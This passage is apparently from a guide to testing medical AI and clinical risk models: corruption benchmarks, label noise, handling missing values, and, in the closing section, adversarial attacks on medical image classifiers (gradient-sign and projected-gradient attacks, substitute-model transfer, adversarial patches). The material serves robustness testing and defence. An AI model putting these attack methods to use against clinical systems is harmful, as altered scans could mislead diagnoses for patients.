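Accuracy on clean images poorly predicted accuracy on corrupted ones. VGG16 was best on clean images, but ViT-B/16, a transformer, beat it by six points on corrupted ones. The relative score can also mislead. VGG16 lost 14.6 points and AlexNet 15.8, yet VGG16 has the worse score, probably because the score averages ratios. A corruption that hardly affects AlexNet has a tiny denominator and gets too much weight. A model that gave every image the same answer would score a perfect 0, because corruption could not make it worse. Testers should report accuracies alongside any relative score,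 preferably for each severity level.

Later benchmarks extend the method to newer models. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces MediMeta-C, which tests models that process images and text together on seven types of corruption at five levels. It applies the same general corruptions to all images, from mammograms to cell microscopy. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) instead matches many of its corruptions to the physics of each machine. For example, it uses Rician noise, the form that random error takes in MRI.

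*MedFM-Robust* (2026) tests large medical models with 40 perturbations across eight kinds of imaging. Models adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lost nearly twice as much performance as fully retrained ones. LoRA-tuned models lost more than 60% at locating a described finding in the image, while models that wrote captions without extra training lost less than 7%. These percentages are hard to compare because they come from different scoring methods. A caption that no longer mentions the disease can still keep much of its score by correctly naming the type of scan.

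A lower severity level can be the harder test. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) compares nine general-purpose vision-language models at low, middle and high severity. Glass blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, caused the largest average loss at the low level and the smallest at the high level. Testing only the highest level could therefore miss the worst result. These scores do not cover explanations.

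### Whether synthetic corruption predicts failure on real scanners

Benchmarks usually change one property of an image at a time, but replacing a scanner changes several at once, including resolution, contrast and noise, and the patients often differ too.

Outside medicine, the evidence for synthetic tests is encouraging. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares models on synthetic corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in bad weather and at night. It reports a very strong correlation and concludes that testers need not collect such images in the wild. But a correlation across models shows only that mostly the same models do well in both tests. It would still be perfect if every model lost twice as much accuracy in real fog as in the synthetic test. The correlation alone therefore can't show whether a clinical model would stay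 within a limit on missed cases, because that depends on the size of the loss.

The medical evidence is less favourable. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) warns that tests using simple perturbations can overestimate robustness because developers often use the same perturbations in training. It instead uses a generative model to redraw a patient's image as if another scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the anatomy. For chest X-rays and mammograms, tests on the redrawn images matched the real loss of performance more closely than tests using simple perturbations, and ranked models more accurately. However, the generative model has to learn from images taken on the scanner it imitates, so the method cannot test performance on a scanner for which no images are available.

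Synthetic corruption is thus useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but approving a model for a particular scanner requires real images from that scanner. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses mammograms from one type of scanner for training and from six other scanner or image types for testing, so a drop in performance is probably due to the equipment. Its chest X-rays come from different hospitals, which also differ in their patients and in how common disease is, so a drop there could have any of these causes. The test also needs enough images from each scanner. One of the mammography scanners contributed only 498, too few to confirm a strict limit.

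### Wrong labels

The tests so far assume that the tester knows the right answer for each patient, but often nobody does. Balendran and colleagues describe several sources of label noise (errors in the recorded answers). Experts disagree when no tissue sample can settle the diagnosis, software makes mistakes when extracting labels from written reports, and one label for a whole image may not fit every part of it. Random label errors are slips that could affect any patient, while systematic errors follow a pattern, as when software overlooks one way of describing a disease.

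Errors in the test labels distort the measured robustness itself. Suppose random slips reverse a share e of the labels. A model with true accuracy A then appears to have accuracy

A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + A(1 − 2e)

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the measured fall in accuracy is the true fall multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong, a true fall of 10 points is measured as 8, so the model looks more robust than it is.

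The distortion is worse for a rare disease. In the earlier X-ray example, 50 of 1,000 patients had a pneumothorax, and blur lowered sensitivity from 90% to 84%. If slips reverse 2% of the labels, one affected patient loses the label and 19 healthy patients gain it, so 19 of the 68 patients now labelled as having a pneumothorax do not have one. At a specificity of 90%, the model correctly leaves most of those 19 unflagged, but these results are counted as misses. Measured sensitivity is therefore 68% on clean images and 63% on blurred ones. The true fall of six points appears as about four, so the model would pass a test that allows a fall of up to five points.

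Systematic labelling errors can completely hide a fall in a model's sensitivity on degraded images. Suppose that 100 patients have a pneumothorax, 80 large and 20 small, and that the labelling software missed all the small ones. The model detects 76 large and 14 small ones on clean images, and 76 large and 4 small ones on blurred images. True sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, but sensitivity measured against the labels is 76 out of 80, or 95%, in both cases. The detected small ones also count as false alarms, and since blur reduces these from 14 to 4, the model appears to improve. Testing more images labelled in the same way would make the estimates more precise but would not correct the error. Radiologists need to reread the test images without seeing the model's output, ideally with a CT scan to settle doubtful cases.

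Testing the effect of wrong training labels requires a separate experiment, in which the developer corrupts the training labels and scores the model on clean ones. *Uncertainty-aware personalized estimation of Parkinson's disease severity from longitudinal speech* follows this design. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the severity scores used for training raised the average error from 0.56 to 1.08 points. The error nearly doubled, but the model's uncertainty estimate rose by only 14%. Random noise is milder than consistent error, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel during training. If the raters had scored every patient three points too high, the model would have learned to do the same. Deliberately planted training examples belong with the other attacks.

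### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to take measurements in practice the same way the model's developers did. Luijken and colleagues prefer this to correcting the predictors statistically, which can widen the gap between development and use. In their clinical examples, ridge regression, which shrinks a model's coefficients to prevent overfitting, did not compensate for a changed measurement.

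Developers can train image models on corrupted copies of images, a form of data augmentation. Di Salvo and colleagues gave each training image either one random corruption of random strength or none. Without augmentation, the average AUC on corrupted test images was 84.1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training method | Average gain in AUC points |
|---|---|
| CutMix (swaps patches between images) | 1.0 |
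| MixUp (blends images) | 2.7 |
| RandAugment (general image changes) | 3.9 |
| Realistic corruptions, tested on new categories | 4.0 |
| Realistic corruptions, tested on the same ones | 9.2 |

The 9.2-point gain applies when the developer has anticipated the right corruptions. When the researchers left a whole category, such as blur, out of training and then tested on it, the gain was 4.0 points, practically the same as with RandAugment. A test that reuses the training corruptions is therefore a poor measure of how a model handles unexpected damage. The comparison covers only corrupted images, so developers have to check separately whether the augmentation reduces accuracy on clean ones.

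Training with realistic noise also works for tabular data, but the blood-pressure example shows its drawbacks. A model trained on the noisier readings is correctly calibrated for them, but its AUC remains 0.736, and its predictions are too cautious for a patient whose nurse takes careful readings. Some training methods deal with wrong labels by giving less weight to cases whose labels are hard to fit. Rare presentations of a disease are also hard to fit, so these methods can give too little weight to the cases most needed for training.

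Software can also reject inputs that it is likely to get wrong. Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, review programs that do this, called run-time monitors. Most reject images that look unlike the training data, which discards some good predictions and lets some wrong ones through. A newer approach tries to detect wrong predictions directly. Pacholec and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by the share of unsafe predictions it catches, the share it misses and the share of sound predictions it discards.

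Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and a monitor rejects 70 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 that the model read correctly. The error rate falls from 10% to 3.4% among the 885 accepted images, but 115 patients need a new image or a human reading, 45 of them unnecessarily. A report that gives only the 3.4% leaves out these rejections and may also leave out which patients they affect. Patients too ill to move may be affected more often, because hospitals X-ray them with portable machines, which produce many of the poor images. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) uses MediMeta-C to examine whether vision-language models can judge image quality. If such a model were used as the monitor, it would also need testing.

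Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks to fit outcomes observed in the new setting. In the blood-pressure example, multiplying every log-odds by 0.8 changes the wrong 88% to the correct 83% and leaves the AUC unchanged. In the diabetes example, the ratio of observed to predicted cases was 0.47 before any change in measurement, and resetting the baseline risk brought it to 1.02 in the same data. Ma and colleagues found no significant benefit from three recalibration methods, but their models were already well calibrated, and they tested recalibration separately from the added noise. The main drawback is that the hospital must first collect enough outcomes of its own. It must also recalibrate again when the equipment changes, because a correction fitted to noisy readings makes predictions from precise readings not extreme enough.

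## Missing values

A model that uses a blood test cannot run as designed when the result is missing, and results are often missing when a doctor needs a prediction. *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model* (Sun, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 13 inputs that helps emergency doctors decide which patients with acute heart failure can safely go home. In a preliminary extraction from hospital records, more than 30% of patients lacked at least one input at the time of that decision.

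When an input is missing, the software can refuse to predict, switch to a model that does not need that input, or fill in an estimate (imputation). The prediction depends on this choice, so a test has to cover the model together with how it handles missing values.

### Why values are missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by what the chance of a gap depends on.

| Mechanism | What the chance of a gap depends on | Example |
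|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the patient | A laboratory breaks a tube of blood |
| Missing at random | Only data in the record | Doctors measure cholesterol less often in young patients, and the record gives everyone's age |
| Missing not at random | The missing value itself, or something nobody recorded | Patients with the weakest lungs are too breathless to finish a lung function test |

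The name "missing at random" is misleading, because young patients in the cholesterol example clearly have more missing values. The term means that among patients of the same age, those with and without a result have similar cholesterol, so the missing values are probably similar to the recorded ones for that age. In the lung example, however, the recorded values come from healthier patients, so an estimate based on them will be too optimistic.

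A tester cannot tell from the records alone whether values are missing at random or not at random, because that would require the missing values. The tester has to ask staff when they order a test and when they skip it. The type of missingness can also differ between a model's development and its use. If the chance that a value is missing depends on the outcome, values may be missing at random in a research dataset, which includes the outcome, but not at random for a new patient, whose outcome is not yet known.

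*Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a review, found that most studies dropped every patient with missing data. The patients who remain can differ from those dropped. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 350,677 patients, of whom only 40,300 had complete data. About 12 in 10,000 patients with complete data developed the cancer within 18 months, compared with 7 in 10,000 of those with missing data.

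When the test included only patients with complete records, 2.7% of those the model ranked in the top 1% had cancer, compared with at most 2.1% when it covered all patients. But it found only 9 of the 253 cancers, while the best method for handling missing values found 60 at the same cut-off.

### Filling a gap for one new patient

When a new patient has missing values, the software has to fill them in using averages or equations stored in advance, because it has only that patient's record, the outcome is unknown, and the doctor needs the prediction at once. Researchers filling gaps in a dataset can draw on thousands of patients with known outcomes and leave the computer running overnight. Hospital computer systems also limit which methods can be used. According to Sun and colleagues, IT teams at several emergency departments confirmed that even some single-imputation methods are very hard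 to install, and hospitals have adopted only simple ones such as filling in the average.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of death after an operation from age and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function:

log-odds = −3 + 0.04 × (age − 60) + 0.02 × (creatinine − 80)

The average patient is 60 years old and has a creatinine of 80 µmol/L. Creatinine rises by 1 µmol/L per year of age on average. An 85-year-old arrives without a creatinine result.

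Mean imputation fills in the average, 80, which gives log-odds of −3 + 1 = −2, a risk of 12%. The method assumes that a patient without a result is average, which is unlikely here because most 85-year-olds have higher creatinine. An explanation method such as SHAP would also score the filled-in 80 as if a laboratory had measured it. For a category such as smoking status, the software fills in the most common answer.

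Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the patient's other data. The stored equation is creatinine = 80 + (age − 60), which gives 105 for this patient. The log-odds are then −1.5 and the risk is 18%. This method assumes that values are missing at random and that creatinine relates to age at the new hospital as it did in the development data. If doctors skipped the test because this patient looked unusually fit, 105 is probably too high.

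When several values are missing, the equation for estimating one may need another missing value. Chained equations solve this by filling every gap with a starting value, such as the mean, then re-estimating each missing value in turn from all the others. The equations need not be linear. *missForestPredict* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses random forests, which average many decision trees. It saves the forest for each variable and each round so that it can repeat the sequence for a single new patient. The method gave competitive results on eight simulated and eight public datasets.

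Multiple imputation draws several plausible values instead of one best guess. During development it has four steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of each missing value from the patient's other data.
2. Draw from it several times, to make several complete copies of the dataset.
3. Fit the prediction model to each copy.
4. Average the coefficients.

For the 85-year-old, three draws might be 85, 105 and 125. They give risks of 13%, 18% and 25%, with an average of 19%. A single regression estimate gave 18%, so multiple imputation barely changes this prediction. It is mainly useful in research, where the spread between copies shows how much uncertainty the missing values add.

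Multiple imputation also usually assumes that values are missing at random, and it is awkward to use on new patients. *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard approach, which adds the new patient's record to the development data and runs the imputation again. This is slow, and the hospital must store other patients' data securely.

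Mi and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that, during model development, random draws must take the outcome into account and a single best guess must not. Random draws that ignore the outcome add unrelated noise, which weakens the association between creatinine and death much as measurement error does. A best guess calculated partly from the outcome already contains information about whether the patient died, so the association looks stronger than it is.

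Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, using a simulation with two predictors, one of which had missing values. They varied the missingness mechanism, the strength of the predictors and the share of missing values (from 10% to 75%), giving 864 combinations. They ran each combination 200 times, with 5,000 patients for developing the model and 5,000 for validating it.

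Regression imputation performed about as well as multiple imputation when the outcome was left out, but including the outcome led to poorly calibrated models. Multiple imputation was more stable across settings. If missing values would also have to be imputed for new patients, calibration was better when developers left the outcome out of multiple imputation too. This biased the model's coefficients, but missing values were then imputed in the same way during development and use.

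### Matching development, validation and use

The creatinine model shows why this consistency matters. If the developers fill gaps with the mean, age partly stands in for the missing results, so its coefficient falls between 0.04, the right value for patients with a creatinine result, and 0.06, the right value for patients without one. This coefficient suits a hospital that also fills gaps with the mean, but it is too high for a hospital that measures creatinine in everyone.

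Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods across the Stages*, compared combinations of methods in 600 simulated scenarios. Each had 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for validation, and 10%, 20% or 50% of one predictor was missing. Unlike Sisk and colleagues, they let the mechanism change between development and validation. Their recommendations depend on what will happen in use:

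| Planned use | Development and validation |
|---|---|
| Every input must be present | Complete data, or multiple imputation that includes the outcome |
| Gaps allowed | The same method as in use, at both stages |

The recommendation for complete inputs does not prevent bias in every case. When whether a value was missing depended on both the value itself and the outcome, every method of filling in the validation data gave a biased estimate of performance on complete records. The recommendation for incomplete inputs is partly true by definition, because the study measures bias as the difference from performance under the planned method. The more informative finding is how often other combinations gave wrong results, including the common practice of validating with multiple imputation and then filling in the mean for new patients.

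QRISK, a British calculator of cardiovascular risk, handles missing values differently in use than in development. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, but the calculator fills gaps with averages, which in QRISK3 depend on age and sex. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that such a tool should ideally have two models, one for complete records and one for incomplete records.

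The study also analysed 6,600 lung surgery patients, 204 of whom died within 90 days. Validating with regression imputation or multiple imputation gave similar performance estimates. When the model was meant to be used with either of these methods, validating it with mean imputation or by dropping incomplete patients gave quite different estimates. The registry had already removed variables with more than 20% of values missing, which may have made the methods look more alike than they are.

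The error in a validation depended mainly on how the validation handled missing values, and much less on how the model's developers had handled them. Someone testing an existing model should therefore handle missing values the way the hospital will, even if the original paper used another method.

Developers can choose how to handle missing values separately for each variable. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* treats a missing entry for a diagnosis such as diabetes as no diabetes. For tests that staff may not have ordered, it adds an input that indicates whether the result is missing. It uses multiple imputation for variables that should always be available when the model is used. Treating a missing diagnosis as no disease is an error when the diagnosis is in another hospital's records.

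### Separate models and trees that accept gaps

Instead of filling gaps, developers can fit a separate submodel for each pattern of available data. In the creatinine example, patients with a result get the model with both inputs, and patients without one get a model that uses only age. Submodels do not require an assumption about the mechanism, but the reasons for each pattern must stay the same. If patients without a creatinine result are mostly fit, their submodel predicts a low risk, which will be wrong at a hospital where results are missing because the laboratory is closed.

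The number of submodels doubles with every input that can be missing. Three such inputs require 8 submodels, and 13 require 8,192. Many patterns of missing inputs will have too few patients to fit a model, and a new patient may have a pattern that never occurred in development.

Sun and colleagues derive each submodel's coefficients from the original model and a set of complete records from the hospital that will use it, rather than fitting each submodel to its own group of patients. In the creatinine example, each year of age brings 1 µmol/L more creatinine on average, so the coefficient for age alone is the original 0.04 plus a correction of 0.02 × 1, or 0.06. The 85-year-old's log-odds are −3 + 0.06 × 25 = −1.5, the same as with regression imputation. In their simulations, the two methods also ranked patients about equally well. A hospital system can store the submodels as a simple table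 of coefficients. Submodels derived this way do not use the fact that a value is missing to predict risk.

Chen and colleagues compared submodels with two forms of imputation. Their pancreatic cancer model uses age, abdominal pain, change in weight, change in a liver enzyme, and HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar. The last three were sometimes missing, so they built eight submodels. They refitted the model on 801,239 patients from 2018 and 2019 and tested it on patients from 2020. They also simulated routine use with 53 weekly batches of about 190,000 patients each.

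Stacked multiple imputation adds new patients to the development data. Fixed chained equations apply stored equations in a set order. The C-index in the table extends the AUC to outcomes that occur over time.

| Result with the refitted model | Submodels | Stacked multiple imputation | Fixed chained equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-index, all 2020 patients | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| C-index, average of weekly batches | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
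| Cancers found in the top 1% (of 253) | 60 | 34 | 52 |
| Cancers found in the top 2.5% (of 253) | 75 | 61 | 78 |
| Minutes per weekly batch | 0.7 | 384 | 20 |

Chen and colleagues prefer fixed chained equations as the best compromise, because submodels require a separate model for every pattern of missing values. But with only eight patterns, submodels look like the better choice, since they ran in under a minute and ranked patients best in the study's own results. The choice would be harder with 13 incomplete inputs.

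The methods ranked differently on calibration. All three were worst calibrated for Black patients, but stacked multiple imputation, which had the lowest C-index, came closest to those patients' observed risk. All three also underestimated risk in the highest-risk 5% of patients. Chen and colleagues suspect that this was because the pandemic reduced diagnoses during the follow-up of the patients used for refitting, which better imputation would not correct.

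Some tree models accept missing values directly. A decision tree sends each patient left or right at every split, for example according to whether creatinine is above 110. During training, software such as XGBoost tries sending all patients without a creatinine result left and then right, and keeps the direction that improves the predictions more. The predictions therefore depend on whether the result is missing, and they can go wrong if the reasons for missing results change. If no training patient at that split lacked a result, the software still picks a direction, but no data support it.

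Other trees use surrogate splits. When creatinine is missing, the tree splits on another variable that divides patients in a similar way, such as age. This assumes the two variables are closely related and fails if the substitute is also missing. Albu and colleagues left such trees out of their comparison, so their results do not show whether accepting missing values works better than filling them in.

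Neural networks can also take the pattern of missing values as an input. *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Hong, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compresses this pattern into a few numbers, so that the model treats similar patterns similarly and can handle patterns absent from its training data. The paper reports better performance than earlier methods on such patterns and after changes in missingness.

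### Missing-value indicators

A missing-value indicator is an extra input that equals 1 if a value is missing and 0 if it is present. The developer still fills the gap, often with the mean or median, and the model learns a coefficient for the indicator:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁ × (measured or filled-in value) + β₂ × (indicator)

Indicators can improve predictions because doctors do not order tests at random. A request for a troponin test, which detects heart damage, suggests that someone suspected a heart attack, whatever the result. The method assumes that staff will keep ordering tests for the same reasons. With many inputs, the indicators can also cause overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data.

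Suppose a hospital orders a test for 30% of its patients. These patients have a risk of 10% and the rest have a risk of 2%, so the overall risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. For simplicity, suppose the model uses only the indicator, so it predicts 10% for tested patients and 2% for the others. The table shows what happens if the same patients attend hospitals with different testing policies.

| Who gets the test | Average predicted risk | True average risk | AUC |
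|---|---|---|---|
| The 30% whom doctors select, as in development | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0.70 |
| Everyone | 10% | 4.4% | 0.50 |
| Nobody | 2% | 4.4% | 0.50 |
| A random 30% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0.50 |

At the hospital that tests everyone, the model overpredicts risk by a factor of 10/4.4, or about 2.3. Recalibration could bring the average prediction down to 4.4%, but it could not restore the ranking, because every patient has the same indicator. With random testing, the average prediction matches the average observed risk, so a tester who compared only those averages would pass the model even though it no longer distinguishes patients at all.

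Evaluating the model on complete records from the first hospital would not reveal the problem either, since the tested patients there do have a risk of 10%. Deleting their test results would reveal it, because the predictions would fall to 2% while the patients' risk stayed at 10%.

In simulations by Sisk and colleagues, when gaps depended on the outcome and new patients had gaps too, a missing-value indicator made the model more accurate than one with no missing data. When new patients had complete data, the same indicator made the average predicted risk too low. Patients with the outcome were more likely to have a gap, so the model predicted lower risk for everyone when there were no gaps. Indicators did no harm when values were missing completely at random or at random, but Sisk and colleagues kept the missingness mechanism the same in development and use throughout. That assumption is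 the one most likely to fail between hospitals.

Missing-value indicators may add less when patients are measured repeatedly. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (Ehrig, Bullock et al., 2025) simulated 250 datasets, each with 250 older patients and five visits per patient, and predicted whether a patient had fallen since the last visit. It removed values for walking speed, balance and two types of medication, at overall rates of 20% and 50%. Adding indicators did not noticeably change the AUC, whether values were missing at random or not at random. One likely reason is that a patient's other visits already provide much of the information an indicator would add. The study did not measure calibration, and its imputation used the outcome, which would be unknown for a new patient.

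Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-aware machine learning using routine laboratory data for distinguishing hepatitis from cirrhosis*, found a large benefit using records of 672 real patients from one Chinese hospital. About half had hepatitis and half had cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver). The researchers trained models on 537 patients and tested them on the other 135, filling missing values with the median.

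| Model | AUC without indicators | AUC with indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Extra Trees (many randomised decision trees) | 0.754 | 0.841 |
| Support vector machine | 0.740 | 0.836 |
| Histogram gradient boosting (trees built in sequence) | 0.797 | 0.822 |

With 135 test patients, an AUC of 0.84 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07. All three models improved, but on the same patients, so their results are not independent evidence. The gradient boosting software can accept missing values directly, but the team filled them in first, so the study does not show whether indicators would help a tree model that handles missing values itself.

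The indicators for AFP and PIVKA-II, two blood markers of liver cancer, were among the most useful. Cirrhosis often leads to liver cancer, so a doctor who orders these tests may already suspect cirrhosis. The study used laboratory results from the whole hospital stay and the diagnosis at discharge, so doctors could have ordered some tests after recognising the disease. Indicators for those tests would partly reflect the doctors' conclusion and be less useful earlier in the stay. Yang and colleagues warn that indicators also depend on local habits, costs and access to care, and that the model needs validation at other hospitals.

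### A test protocol

The test needs records as they stood when the model would have run, so a creatinine result that arrived two hours later counts as missing. The tester also needs a group of patients with few gaps, because only recorded values can be deleted. These patients may be unusual, so the report should also include results from all patients with their natural gaps.

1. Fix the whole procedure. Use the same fill-in values, equations or submodels as the hospital will use, and do not re-estimate them on the test data. If the only available data are the development data, Mi and colleagues recommend drawing the bootstrap samples (random resamples of the patients) first and imputing within each one. Imputing first would let information from development leak into the validation.

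2. Remove values in realistic patterns. One lost tube removes every result from that sample. Suppose that ten results each have a 20% chance of being missing. If the gaps are independent, only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of patients have complete data, but if all ten come from one tube, 80% do. The simplest method is to copy the pattern of gaps from a randomly chosen real patient. To simulate values missing at random, choose a patient of similar age and with similar diagnoses.

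3. Remove values that are missing not at random. Ehrig and colleagues, for example, deleted walking speeds only from the slowest quarter of measurements, with a probability of 70% at the higher rate. Deleting the highest laboratory values in one run and the lowest in another shows which direction does more damage.

4. Remove whole variables, one at a time and then in groups that share a machine or laboratory. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, notes that a variable can be missing for every patient at a site. Include variables that had no gaps in development. Check that the software reports the gap or handles it as planned, because a program that silently reads a missing creatinine as 0 will return a confident but wrong risk.

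5. Vary the rate. Sisk and colleagues used 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%, and the hospital's own rate should be among the values tested. Lower rates matter too if the model uses indicators, submodels or trees that accept gaps. Deleting values cannot imitate a hospital that tests more patients, so this part needs data from another site, or from a period when staff tested almost everyone.

6. Repeat each random removal many times and report the average and the spread. For each pattern and rate, give the AUC, the calibration slope, the average predicted and observed risk, and the sensitivity and specificity at the clinic's fixed threshold. Report patients with and without gaps separately. Also state how many patients received no prediction, and which groups they came from.

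## Deliberate attacks on images, signals and records

An attacker looks for any change within the perturbation budget that makes the model fail, and a tester does the same in a worst-case test. Accidental errors rarely produce such a change, so a model can pass every test in the previous two sections and still fail this one.

### One step along the gradient

The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method. It uses the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The software computes the derivative of the loss L with respect to every pixel, in the same kind of backward pass that produces a saliency map. It keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss:

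x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image and y the correct answer. A linear model shows why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. Suppose the model reads an image of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results to get the log-odds of a disease. A healthy patient's image gives a risk of 12%, or a log-odds of −1.99.

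If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 2/255, one pixel can move the log-odds by only 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.00008. The attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, so every change raises the log-odds. Together the changes raise them by 50,176 × 0.01 × 2/255 = 3.94, and the predicted risk rises from 12% to 87%.

If the tester instead changes every pixel by the same amount but picks the signs at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical total grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it is √50,176 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.018. In a typical run, this moves the risk from 12% to at most about 12.2%. The attack's effect is 224 times larger than the typical effect of the noise. Repeating the noise test thousands of times would not reveal the attack, and random noise would have to exceed the whole brightness range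 to typically have the same effect. A random-noise test therefore does not show how well a model will withstand an attack.

### Many small steps

For a linear model, one step finds the exact worst case. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that was right at the start can be wrong by the end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

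xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keeps brightness within the valid range. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes PGD as the most common algorithm for finding attacks under this kind of limit.

In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) ran both methods on three cancer models. The models classified lung nodules on CT, breast lesions on mammograms and brain lesions on MRI. PGD took 10 steps of ε/4 each. The table gives accuracy in percent.

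| Budget ε | CT, one step | CT, PGD | Mammography, one step | Mammography, PGD | MRI, one step | MRI, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 75.4 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| 0.001 | 52.0 | 41.8 | 47.0 | 45.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 |
| 0.002 | 34.6 | 26.9 | 30.0 | 27.7 | 56.4 | 24.3 |
| 0.004 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 23.9 | 43.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.006 | 31.6 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 40.4 | 6.4 |

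At a budget of 0.004, the MRI model kept 43% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 6% under PGD, so testing with the one-step attack alone would have overstated its robustness. For CT, accuracy under the one-step attack rose slightly when the budget grew from 0.004 to 0.006. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy under the best possible attack cannot rise, and the one-step method must have missed that attack at 0.006. PGD can miss it too, so the accuracy measured under PGD is an upper limit on what the model would keep against the best possible attack.

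### The often-quoted figures for a budget of 0.004

Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, repeat the PGD results at 0.004 (25.6%, 23.9% and 6.4%) without the accuracies on clean images. The three figures are accuracies, but the original study's abstract makes them easy to misread as error rates because it puts them in brackets after a statement that most images were misclassified. The journal version of the study (2022) has "Robustness" in its title in place of "Stability".

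On clean images, the models were wrong 24.6%, 23.6% and 6.4% of the time, almost exactly their accuracy under attack. The models choose between two answers, so these figures fit an attack that flipped nearly every prediction, including the wrong ones, which became right. The software probably pushed each image away from the model's own prediction rather than from the true diagnosis. An attack based on the true diagnoses would have left the existing errors alone, and accuracy would have fallen to about zero.

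At a budget of 0.004, all three models failed almost completely, so their fragility can be compared only at the smaller budgets. The MRI model had the lowest accuracy under attack, 6.4%, because it had the highest accuracy before the attack, so that figure is not evidence that it is the most fragile.

The size of the budget is also uncertain. Joel and colleagues' supplement describes pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, where a change of 0.004 is about one grey level in 256. But their methods section mentions rescaling the pixels to unit variance, which would make 0.004 a different change in the original image.

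The same perturbation budget cut accuracy only from 86% to 72% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, and hardly at all on handwritten digits, so Joel and colleagues concluded that medical models are more vulnerable than others. They suggest that standardised images and oversized networks may be responsible. Image size may also contribute, because in the linear example a fixed budget does more damage to images with more pixels, and CIFAR-10 photographs have only 32 × 32.

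### Attacks without a copy of the model

Both gradient methods require access to the model's internals. The hospital employee in the earlier pneumothorax example could run the software but had no copy of it. Such an attacker could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the output changes, but for a 224 × 224 image this takes more than 50,000 runs per step. It is usually easier to train a substitute model, attack that, and submit the altered image to the real one. An attack that works on both models is said to transfer.

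*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) was an early test of deliberate attacks on medical image models. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues trained models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, pneumothorax on chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) with 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 0.02, first on the model itself and then on a separately trained model with the same architecture. A 2019 article in *Science* brought the work to a wider audience.

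They also tested adversarial patches, which are visible pictures pasted over part of the image. The software optimises one patch over the whole training set, at many positions, angles and sizes, so that it works on any image. As a control, they used patches made from the ordinary images that the model classified most confidently.

| Accuracy (%) | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
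| PGD on the model itself | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD transferred from a substitute | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Patch made on the model itself | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Patch transferred from a substitute | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Patch from an ordinary image | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

Withholding the model from the attacker gave little protection. The attacker's substitute model had the same architecture, which makes the attack easier, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that this is realistic because most medical image models start from one of a few public networks.

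With the control patch on chest X-rays, accuracy fell by less than three points, but the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Most of the test X-rays probably came from healthy patients, so a model could keep most of its accuracy while losing almost all ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones.

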